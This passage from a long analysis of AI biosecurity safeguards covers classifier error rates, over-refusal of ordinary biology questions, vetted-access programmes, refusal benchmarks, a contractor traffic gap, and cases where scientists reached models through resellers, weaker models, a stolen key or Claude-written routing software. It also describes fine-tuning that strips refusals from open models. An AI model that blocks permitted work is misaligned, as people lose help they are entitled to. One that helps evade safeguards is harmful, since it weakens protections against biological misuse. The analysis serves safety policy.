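A single flag is therefore very poor evidence against the person who triggered it. If a company closed accounts after one flag, it would expel about 500 innocent users for every malicious one. A fallback is a much better response, because most innocent users would only get a somewhat worse answer. The classifier may still be worthwhile, since it stops 95 per cent of the malicious requests in this example. Giving 500 innocent users worse answers is easy to justify if it stops someone who might otherwise kill thousands,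 but much harder if nearly all malicious requests come from people who would never manage to cause harm.

Looking at a user's whole account helps, though less than one might expect. Suppose 10 million users, 10 of them malicious, each send two requests. If false alarms were random, two or three harmless users and nine malicious ones would be flagged twice, so a second flag would be strong evidence of malice.

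But false alarms fall mostly on biologists. Suppose that one user in a hundred is a biologist and that only biologists trigger false alarms, on one request in twenty. The overall false positive rate is still 0.05 per cent, but about 250 harmless biologists now receive two flags. The nine malicious users make up only about one in 29 of the people flagged twice, so repeated flags are mainly a sign that someone works in biology. To separate scientists from attackers, the company needs information from outside the conversation, such as who the user is, where they work and what the work is for.

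### The complaints and Anthropic's reply

Many complaints about Fable 5 concerned ordinary questions. In June an anonymous biologist wrote in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that the launch safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also suspected that the system might refuse everything from a user who had shown an interest in biology in the past. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that users' sessions had sometimes stopped mid-task and that the blocking had become a running joke.

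Professional scientists had a more serious complaint. At launch, Anthropic promoted the underlying model's ability in drug design, citing promising candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets and some steps completed about ten times faster. But drug designers who asked Fable 5 for help got an older model. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, parodied the model: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Anthropic's testing shows why it is hard to make an exception for medicine. The company tested the model on designing modified viruses that deliver gene therapies, and warned that the same ability could help someone design dangerous viruses.

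The anonymous biologist also objected that outsiders could not inspect the tests behind the block. Anthropic had named its biological risk tests in the model's system card, but the biologist could not see the questions, the model's answers or the grading details. The biologist instead spent about an hour on BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that Anthropic does share, and reported several errors. For example, one question was about which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from a mouse.

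Mistakes in one benchmark do not show that the confidential risk tests are also faulty, and the biologist conceded that some of the criticisms might be wrong. The post also carried advertising from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, and drew on its essays. The complaint about secrecy is still reasonable. Companies have good reasons not to publish questions about weapons, but a company that restricts a whole science based on confidential tests could let independent experts examine the tests and report on their quality.

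Some of the pressure was commercial. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the interventions were a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly for this reason. His company presumably benefits when customers use several models, so his account is weak evidence of how many would leave.

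Anthropic replies that a broad block let it release Fable 5 to everyone else while it improved the classifier. Waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is a good answer to the charge that the block took something away from biologists, because they could still use an Opus model, as they had before the launch.

This argument doesn't fully explain why health and coursework questions had to wait. Anthropic had written lists of allowed content since its first classifiers, and neither kind of question has much to do with weapons. The company says precise classifiers take time to tune and to test against jailbreaks. That is plausible, but a rough exemption for everyday medical questions might have avoided much of the anger. The argument also doesn't help professional biologists, who need the dual-use content that the August revision left blocked.

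### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets professionals use Claude models with biology safeguards designed for their research and development. Members can use Opus and Sonnet models, as well as Claude Mythos. Mythos is the same model as Claude Fable, the general version, but is sold to vetted users with fewer restrictions in their field.

The biology rules are more permissive for members but still apply, and all the other safeguards stay in place. For example, a biologist in the programme doesn't gain the extra cybersecurity abilities that Anthropic offers security specialists through a separate programme.

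The benefit depends on the work. In September Anthropic reported that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 chosen targets did so in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the next version scored 85.1 per cent on a test of protein design, while Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 per cent with its safeguards off. A protein designer might therefore gain more from looser rules on Opus than from moving up to Mythos, if the programme's rules for that task come close to having no safeguards.

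The safeguards matter much less for scientific work in general. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a broad test of scientific computing, compared with 75.3 for Mythos 5.2. The two are the same model, so the gap of 0.7 points comes from tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The small average difference should reassure most scientists, but it is almost no guide to how much the safeguards affect virologists.

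The US government has strongly influenced who gets these models. Soon after the June launch, it issued an export control directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline. Turner reported for the news site Digit that Anthropic was preparing to restore Fable 5 worldwide after the government lifted the controls. Mythos 5 returned only to some US organisations, with the government's approval.

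Anthropic then developed the biology access programme in partnership with the government. In its September launch announcement, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants, also with the government, and was coordinating with officials to admit more organisations at home and abroad. The announcement doesn't describe the checks an applicant has to pass, or explain whether officials check individual applicants or only agree the general terms.

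The number of scientists who have benefited is also unclear. Anthropic described the organisations with access to Mythos 5.1 as a small set, all in the United States. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, life scientists could apply through the programme, but neither the September announcement nor the Mythos 5.2 page names any members or gives their number.

In October, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) named six organisations that had worked closely with the company's scientists over several months: BigHat Biosciences, Bristol Myers Squibb, Divergence Labs, Enveda, Generate Biomedicines and The Column Group. These are research partnerships, so the list doesn't show who has joined the verification programme, but it does suggest that the scientists with the closest access to Anthropic work mainly for drug companies and their investors.

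### OpenAI's arrangements for biologists

OpenAI has the same problem. It acknowledges, on the page for its special access programme for selected institutions, that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. It now offers several ways around them, with different models and conditions.

One OpenAI programme gives organisations fewer restrictions on its general models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research has to fit the institution's mission, and the customer may use the model only for the purposes described in its application. Acceptable purposes are broad and include vaccine development, public health, diagnostics and supervised teaching.

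The form also asks about controls inside the organisation, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. A customer that suspects misuse or unauthorised access must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend access at its own discretion, and most customers must cover any third-party claims that result from a breach of the terms. These terms give customers a strong reason to watch their own staff, which matters because OpenAI can't easily see what happens inside their laboratories.

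Much of this depends on honest answers. OpenAI can check someone's identity and ask for documents, but it would struggle to verify that an institution carries out its reviews carefully. An established laboratory may have excellent credentials and still employ someone who would misuse the access. The biodefence laboratory that employed Bruce Ivins would probably have passed an institutional check.

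The other routes give access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models that OpenAI built for life science research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) named Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. Access began with US enterprise customers in April and opened to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a help page updated in November, describes two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and requires a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly, even though its tasks are more routine. This makes sense if Research customers have passed closer checks, because OpenAI then has less need to watch each conversation, though a mistake in those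 checks also matters more.

| Programme | Models | Who can apply | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | Life science professionals; only US organisations had Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 | Safeguards outside biology remain |
| OpenAI's trusted access for biology research | OpenAI's general models | Organisations with a suitable research purpose | Approved uses only |
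| Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind 5.5 | Eligible organisations worldwide | Internal work only; stricter monitoring |
| Rosalind Research | GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | Internal work only |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | GPT-Rosalind | Laboratories at US universities | No API access |

Approval for one programme doesn't carry over to another, and approving an organisation doesn't automatically give its staff access. An authorised member applies, an owner or administrator accepts the terms, and someone then has to enable the model for each approved user. Customers can't build the model into products for outsiders, since that would give access to people OpenAI hasn't checked.

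OpenAI has published more about what it asks of applicants than Anthropic did in its launch announcements, and its programme reached customers abroad earlier. Neither difference makes the programme safer, and nobody outside the two companies can compare how many unsuitable applicants each has rejected or how often vetted users have caused concern.

### Who is left out

These programmes suit large organisations best. A pharmaceutical company already runs background checks and has a compliance department and lawyers who can assess the liability clause. A start-up with five employees may have no one who could credibly serve as the insider-threat lead, and an independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them.

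University laboratories are in a better position, at least in the United States, because the head of a laboratory can apply under OpenAI's academic plan without an enterprise agreement. But a university email address isn't enough to qualify, and approval of one laboratory doesn't extend to others in the same department. There is also no API access, which makes the model harder to connect to a laboratory's own software.

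Anthropic has made its ordinary products cheaper for scientists but hasn't given all of them access to its best biology model. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 places for scientists around the world on a discounted plan, with standard seats free for a year and premium seats at $15 a month. Life scientists without special access still had to use Opus models for restricted work. Anthropic also gives free credits to research projects through its AI for Science programme. It screens those projects for biosecurity risks, but successful applicants get no access to nonpublic models. Anthropic says it couldn't sustain such access in a free programme with so many users. Scientists who pass this screening therefore still need to pass another safety check to use Mythos.

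There is a safety case for excluding laboratories with weak controls, since stolen passwords or careless colleagues could expose the model even if the scientists mean well. But the conditions measure how well an organisation is run, and only partly whether its scientists are dangerous, so they will exclude many harmless people who lack administrative support. A university could reduce this problem by managing access for all its small laboratories, much as many universities already handle the approval of hazardous experiments.

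Researchers outside the United States face a further obstacle. OpenAI offers access worldwide to organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement, but its academic plan covers only US universities. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to US organisations, which excluded foreign scientists altogether, however careful their institutions were. Nationality is a poor guide to whether a particular scientist is a threat, though it may be more relevant to worries about foreign weapons programmes, which a company can't easily investigate. Excluding foreign scientists could do considerable harm during an outbreak abroad, when local scientists may have the samples and the most urgent questions but only a weaker model.

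### Monitoring and confidential data

A scientist who gets access may have to let the AI company keep a record of the work. A drug developer's prompts can reveal an unpublished target or an unpatented molecule, and a hospital's may contain information about patients. Deleting the records immediately would protect confidentiality, but it would also make it harder for the AI company to recognise someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking questions.

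Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default. It has developed an alternative for businesses, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with input from more than 100 customers. The customer stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud, where Anthropic's automated monitoring can check them. By default, the customer's staff carry out any human review that is needed. Anthropic says this gives customers the same privacy as a policy of keeping no data.

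The arrangement should work well against a rogue employee, since the employer knows the person and the project better than Anthropic does. It is much weaker if the organisation itself is the problem, because the people under suspicion would be reviewing their own work. The main safeguard is then the initial vetting. Separate storage could also make it harder to connect related activity at different customers, unless the monitoring system shares enough information to reveal the link.

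At launch, all Fable 5 users had to accept the 30-day retention rule. From September, eligible business customers could use Fable without retention while they waited for the new system, which Anthropic began to introduce in phases in the autumn of 2026. For those customers, Anthropic gave up some of its ability to review past conversations and had to rely more on classifiers that act immediately.

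The interim rules for Mythos 5.2 are stricter. Customers in the cybersecurity programme could keep any existing agreement that their data would not be stored, but Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists. A biotechnology company that wanted the strongest model therefore seems to have had to accept 30 days of storage or wait.

OpenAI's approval for GPT-Rosalind doesn't automatically include zero data retention either, though by default the company doesn't train its models on enterprise customers' data. Its enterprise privacy arrangements also don't automatically cover the academic plan, so a university laboratory has to check separately what protection its unpublished results will have.

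## How well the safeguards have held in tests and in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from the companies that built the safeguards. Outside testers usually have only the access a customer has, but they can ask every company's models the same questions and compare the answers.

### BioTIER

The most systematic comparison of this kind comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions by hand and sorted them by risk:

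- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 questions) covers the narrow band of knowledge that bears most directly on mass harm. Models should refuse these questions for all ordinary users.
- **Biomedical dual-use research of concern** (149 questions) covers knowledge that could be misused but that some scientists need. Models should refuse these for the general public and answer them for vetted researchers.
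- **Related Biology** (144 questions) is harmless, and models should always answer. Ten of its 24 themes lie close to the boundary, with general or widely known facts about risky subjects.

The first two sets produce a refusal score and the third produces a permission score. Neither score is useful alone, because a model could get full marks for refusal by refusing everything, or for permission by answering everything.

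The researchers asked each model each question ten times, each time in a single message. If the company's filter blocked the answer, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the answer contained the specific information requested. A full answer counted as an answer even if it came with a warning, and one that gave only generalities counted as a refusal.

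Refusal scores ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 per cent. Eight versions of Claude Opus and Sonnet scored above 90, and no other company's model scored above 80.2. The best open-weight model scored 47.1. Permission scores varied much less, with most models above 98 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest refusal score, had the lowest permission score, 76.3 per cent, because it wrongly refused about 34 of the 144 harmless questions.

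SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that the two errors do not trade off one for one. The main example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose refusal score rose by 28 points between two runs of the test while its permission score moved by no more than about 2 points.

Gemini started from a low score, however, so its improvement shows only that a permissive model can become stricter without refusing many more harmless questions. Two versions of Claude are a better guide to models that already refuse most restricted questions. Opus 4.7 refused 95.5 per cent of these questions and Opus 4.8 refused 94.9 per cent, a difference of two or three questions, but Opus 4.8 answered at least 11 more of the harmless ones. Some trade-off remains at this level, since every model that scored above 90 on refusal scored below 90 on permission.

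The two Claude models that refused harmless questions most often did so mainly on themes close to the boundary. Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. A company can fix this sort of mistake by writing better rules, as Anthropic tried to do for Fable 5 in August.

The failures were also concentrated in one theme, which the researchers keep anonymous. It accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the restricted questions that the four strictest models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every question in it. Random errors would be spread more evenly, so the developers probably share an omission in their rules or training data. Someone who tried several companies' models would find the same weakness in all of them.

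A middling refusal score is hard to interpret. A model would score about 63 per cent if it refused every question in the most dangerous set and answered every dual-use one, which some biologists would call the right policy for everybody. A much more dangerous model that refused 63 per cent of the questions in each set would get the same score.

### Scores that move

SecureBio's summary says that scores change "from one day to the next", but the published test runs are too far apart to show daily changes. The researchers ran the test twice on four models, in May and on 2 July 2026, with the same questions and grading.

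| Model | Refusal score in May | Refusal score in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

Gemini's refusal score rose apparently because Google added a filter outside the model when it was already on sale. In May none of Gemini's refusals came from such a filter, and in July nearly all of them did. A refusal score therefore describes a service on a particular date, and a customer or regulator who relies on a score from the launch may be relying on safeguards that are no longer in place.

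The two falls are harder to explain, and outsiders can't tell whether they were deliberate or accidental. The changes were spread across both restricted sets, including the one that no ordinary user should get answers to, so they don't look like a company loosening its rules to help scientists. Users with harmless questions also gained very little, because the permission scores had almost no room to improve.

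BioTIER also uses plainly worded questions that don't test resistance to jailbreaks, which SecureBio has left for later work. BioTIER's scoring records whether an answer contains what the user asked for, but not whether the answer is correct or useful.

The second limit matters because a model's willingness to help differs from its ability to help. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to design toxin-like proteins and used software to predict whether each result was a plausible protein and toxic. They made nothing in a laboratory. One model refused 42 per cent of the requests and another refused none, yet for each model about 24 per cent of requests produced a sequence that the software flagged. Across all the models, refusal rates had almost no correlation with predicted danger, partly because many permissive models were too poor at biology to produce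 anything plausible. A low BioTIER score is therefore much less alarming for an old, weak model than for a strong one.

### What a small classifier can show

Quan and colleagues, most of whom work at Peking University, also built a classifier called BioSafe-Guard, which reads a request before the main model does and blocks it if it seems to ask for a toxin. They started with a small language model trained on biomedical papers and trained it further on just 600 prompts, half of them requests for toxins and half for harmless proteins.

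In the main test, BioSafe-Guard caught all but 7 of 631 new toxin requests (98.9 per cent) and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of 300 harmless ones. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety filter from Meta, caught about 84 per cent and wrongly blocked 11 per cent. The result suggests that a small company without much data could build a decent filter for one narrow kind of request. A firm that builds a service on somebody else's model could add one too, so cost is not a good reason to have no filter.

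There are several reasons not to read 98.9 per cent as the chance of stopping an attacker. One is that the test was too small to measure the miss rate precisely. Seven misses in 631 prompts are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about half a per cent to more than 2 per cent. Even with no misses, a test of 631 prompts could not rule out a miss rate of about one in 200.

The test prompts also resemble the training prompts. None appeared in both sets, but both sets came from the same protein database, and most of the benchmark follows a single English template. The test therefore mainly measures whether the classifier recognises a familiar kind of request. When the researchers disguised the purpose of the requests, the share that the classifier missed rose about sevenfold, from 1.1 to 8 per cent.

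The biggest difference between testing and real use is that an attacker can keep trying. At a miss rate of 1.1 per cent, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one through. At 8 per cent, 28 attempts would give a 90 per cent chance. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure, which improves the odds, but each failure also gives the company another chance to notice the account. A test that sends every prompt only once doesn't measure either effect.

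Getting past the safeguards once does not bring someone close to having a weapon, which is why Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks in its own tests. But a test can only show how well safeguards hold against determined people if determined people take part in it. The 198,000 attempts that testers made on Anthropic's production system are therefore much better evidence of its strength than any score on a few hundred fixed prompts.

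Test results depend on who is attacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attacks Anthropic's safeguards. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) concludes from the company's August 2026 assessment that the institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than all of Anthropic's other sources. If so, results from Anthropic's paid programme partly reflect the limits of its participants. Zvi doubts that even the institute comes close to finding everything attackers could.

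The comparison also casts doubt on Anthropic's goal of improving its internal testers until they find more potential jailbreaks than everyone in its public reward programmes combined. That would be real progress, but the goal is too low if a government team already does considerably better.

### Accuracy and coverage

All of these tests send prompts to a classifier that is switched on, but in actual use some traffic may never reach it. A classifier's accuracy is how often it is right about the traffic it screens, and its coverage is the share of all traffic it screens. The proportion of harmful requests it stops is roughly the share of them it screens multiplied by the share of those it detects.

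A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests it screens, but screens only 90 per cent of them, stops about 89 per cent overall. Raising its detection rate to 99.9 per cent would add less than one percentage point, while screening every request would add almost ten. Nearly all published research is about improving detection, perhaps because that makes for better papers.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed a serious failure in its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. During that time, roughly 50,000 people generated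 about 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a flag on the contractors' traffic that was intended only for internal use. The flag turned off blocking. It also turned off logging, so nothing that should have triggered the classifier reached a reviewer.

The vetting of contractors, a third layer, was also weak. Outside vendors did the vetting, and Anthropic admitted that many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people who seek known weapons. Anthropic thought such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. Most of the contractors could also hold open-ended conversations with the models, which are more useful to an attacker than rating a fixed set of answers.

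Anthropic had no logs of flagged traffic, so it reviewed the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent during the period and mark harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors were supposed to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use and no clearly concerning misuse.

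This is fairly reassuring. Most of the conversations were short, whereas the help that worries Anthropic most would take weeks or months. But a classifier with its own miss rate did the review, and staff checked fewer than a hundred transcripts by hand. If one of the 50,000 had been an attacker, the review might have identified the person, but only months after the model had given the help.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it corrected its previous Risk Report. In February, while the classifiers were still off for contractors, it had rated the risk from its models as "very low" without considering the feedback platforms. It now rates the February risk as "low". In the August report, Anthropic made the same change to its rating for misalignment, meaning harm from a model's own aims, but it made that judgement separately, because of incidents in cybersecurity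 tests.

Raising the risk rating was reasonable even though no misuse by the contractors was found, because the February rating rested on a false belief about coverage. Anthropic was right that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Zvi also considers this the main worry. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route the classifiers didn't cover rather than defeated the classifiers themselves.

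A smaller incident on the same platforms supports his view. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they used Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

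Testing whether a classifier covers every route into a company's models should be easier than testing how accurate it is. The company could regularly send through each route a harmless message that the classifier is designed to block, and raise an alarm whenever a model answers. This check needs no expert attackers and would probably have found the contractor gap in its first week.

### The five cases of September 2026

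The biological classifiers were running in the cases Anthropic published in its September threat report, and in most of them they worked as designed. The problem was that the scientists were working from places where Anthropic does not offer its models, or reached the models through resellers that hid the scientists' identities.

| Case | Subject of the research | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
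| 1 | Changing how a virus spreads and evades immunity | Blocked every exchange about the original proposal |
| 2 | Adapting an animal virus to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | How a group of viruses evades immunity | Allowed it |
| 4 | A catalogue of venom toxins and the design of new ones | Allowed most of it |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins by computer | Allowed most of it |

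In the first case, the layers worked in sequence. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and staff then investigated because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, which a classifier could not have discovered from one message.

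Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform then began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the software for this, because the operator had described it as a remedy for excessive refusals and a classifier that looks for dangerous biology is unlikely to flag ordinary programming. Claude also helped edit later documents from the same research. The classifier prevented the scientists from getting help with their proposal, but Anthropic did not stop their project.

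In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it on Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Those two models had BioTIER refusal scores of 28 and 41 per cent, compared with over 90 for the company's best-protected models. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a stronger model could have given. This defence depends on the least protected models staying weak. Cheap models improve every year, so each new generation would give more help with this kind of work unless Anthropic extends the stricter classifiers to them.

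In the third case, a customer of a reseller used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. That decision was defensible under the classifier's rules, but it may still have been a mistake, because the same knowledge could help someone keep the virus dangerous.

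A more accurate classifier or wider coverage would not have changed the outcome of the last three cases, because the classifier screened the traffic and mostly applied its narrow rules as written. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, so they do not test the much broader rules that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.

Anthropic could not determine what the scientists intended, because nearly every fact had an innocent explanation. Research on how a virus adapts to mammals can give early warning of a pandemic. The venom project had an explicit medical purpose, and its catalogue included molecules that could relieve pain as well as ones that could paralyse. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

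Secrecy is limited evidence of misuse, because any scientist in an excluded country has to hide their location to use Claude, whatever the work is for. The fifth case is more troubling because the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national research programme. But a researcher might also do that to protect unpublished results.

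A user's connection to an adversarial state isn't enough to identify misuse. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outside experts can't check Anthropic's judgement of the five cases because the company withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques.

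Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use its models, which it could establish without knowing what the research was for. If a scientist had done the same work in a permitted country, Anthropic would have had to judge the research itself.

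## What classifiers on closed models cannot reach

Anthropic could block, investigate and ban the scientists in those five cases because it controls access to its models. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it publishes the model's files. A classifier runs separately from the model, so whoever runs the downloaded files decides whether to use one. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can screen its customers' requests, but customers who dislike the filter can switch to another host or run the model on their own hardware.

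Refusal training is part of the model itself, so it remains after download, but it is easy to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing techniques for making a model resist tampering. The developer of an open-weight model also can't recall downloaded copies to fix a mistake, whereas Google could add a filter to Gemini after it went on sale.

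### How far behind open models are

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones at the start of December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

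Raschka's figures don't show the gap narrowing steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June with almost all biology requests blocked. An open-weight model therefore overtook Fable 5 in general ability in less than five months. If its ability in biology kept pace, anyone with enough computing power can now get help similar to what Fable 5 blocks, with no classifier to stop them.

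But open models' ability in biology may not have kept pace with their general ability. Two models with the same score on a general index can differ widely in one field. The UK AI Security Institute measured cyber abilities separately and found a somewhat longer lag than the general index shows. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

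A developer can also deliberately limit a single ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights. A company could do the same for biology, and the model's scores on general benchmarks might hardly change.

Biology also depends on data that are expensive to collect. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, predicts that gaps in the data will widen the divide between open and proprietary models. Open models would then lag behind proprietary ones for longer in biology than they do in general, at least for work that needs unpublished laboratory results. The longer lag would matter much less for a novice who wants help with a known threat, since most of what they lack is already in textbooks and papers.

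### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Since a user can remove anything a developer adds around an open model, the main alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In the main public experiment on this with language models, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents about dual-use biology removed.

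Their filter first searched each document for words on a list. The stricter version removed every document with at least two of these words, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the suspicious documents in the final stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

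The researchers then gave the models a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on it than the unfiltered one, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The effect was also fairly durable. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

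This is a large improvement on a very low baseline. O'Brien and colleagues say 10,000 steps is not a lot, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect finding good training material to be harder. The makers of the test they used reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute.

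Filtering also cannot stop a model from using a fact that someone supplies in the conversation, no matter how thorough the filtering is. For a hosted model this could be an advantage, because the company could connect a filtered model to a restricted library that only vetted scientists can use. The developer of an open-weight model, however, cannot control what users give the model to read.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to the strongest models. The experiment used small models that were not trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. A stronger model may be better at inferring the missing information. Standard tests may also fail to show what useful knowledge a virologist would find lacking in a model trained without 8 per cent of its documents. O'Brien and colleagues share this concern.

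### Models that work on sequences

Specialised biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of conversation. A protein is a chain of amino acids. To train a typical protein model, the developer hides some of the amino acids, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. A scientist can then use the model to estimate how a mutation would change what a protein does, and some models can propose new proteins. A classifier built for conversations has no conversation to check when someone uses these models, and the models don't process any information about the user's purpose that could lead them to refuse.

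These models are usually open-weight and far smaller than the leading chatbots, which makes them easier to run and alter. Their developers have mostly relied on leaving certain data out of training. Evo 2, which models whole genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

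Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested data filtering in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and compared the models' performance on viral and other proteins.

Leaving viral proteins out of the training data mainly weakened predictions about viral proteins, and the effect was more selective in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins made only 36 per cent of that gain (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 60), but 99 per cent of the gain on other proteins. Developers can therefore remove much of a model's skill with viral proteins while leaving it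 almost as useful to scientists who work on other proteins.

Further training on the missing sequences largely undid the safeguard. It restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, so attackers using protein models would face little of the data scarcity that O'Brien and colleagues had hoped would hold them back.

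The study may overstate or understate the risk. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design, which is relatively poor at viral proteins. They tried only one way of restoring the lost ability, and cheaper ones may exist. They also measured skill at prediction rather than the ability to cause harm, and no accepted test connects the two for models of this kind.

They conclude that developers may have to control access to the models themselves or to the data from which models learn dual-use skills. Their results give some support to controlling data. When they removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the models mostly lost skill with those groups and did not make up for it by learning from the others. So restricting new data on a few dangerous families could work without restricting all virology data, though it would not affect sequences that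 are already public.

Some companies already sell controlled access to biological design models. NTI's horizon scan describes a growing number that offer biological design through websites and APIs while keeping their models and data private. These companies can check their customers and screen requests, much as Anthropic or OpenAI can. One drawback is that outsiders can see less of what the models can do.

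### Screening DNA orders

A model, open or closed, produces only text or a digital sequence. Someone who wants to build what the model describes will often need synthetic DNA, and the companies that make the DNA can screen the order whichever model the customer used. Screening can therefore catch some misuse that classifiers on closed models can't.

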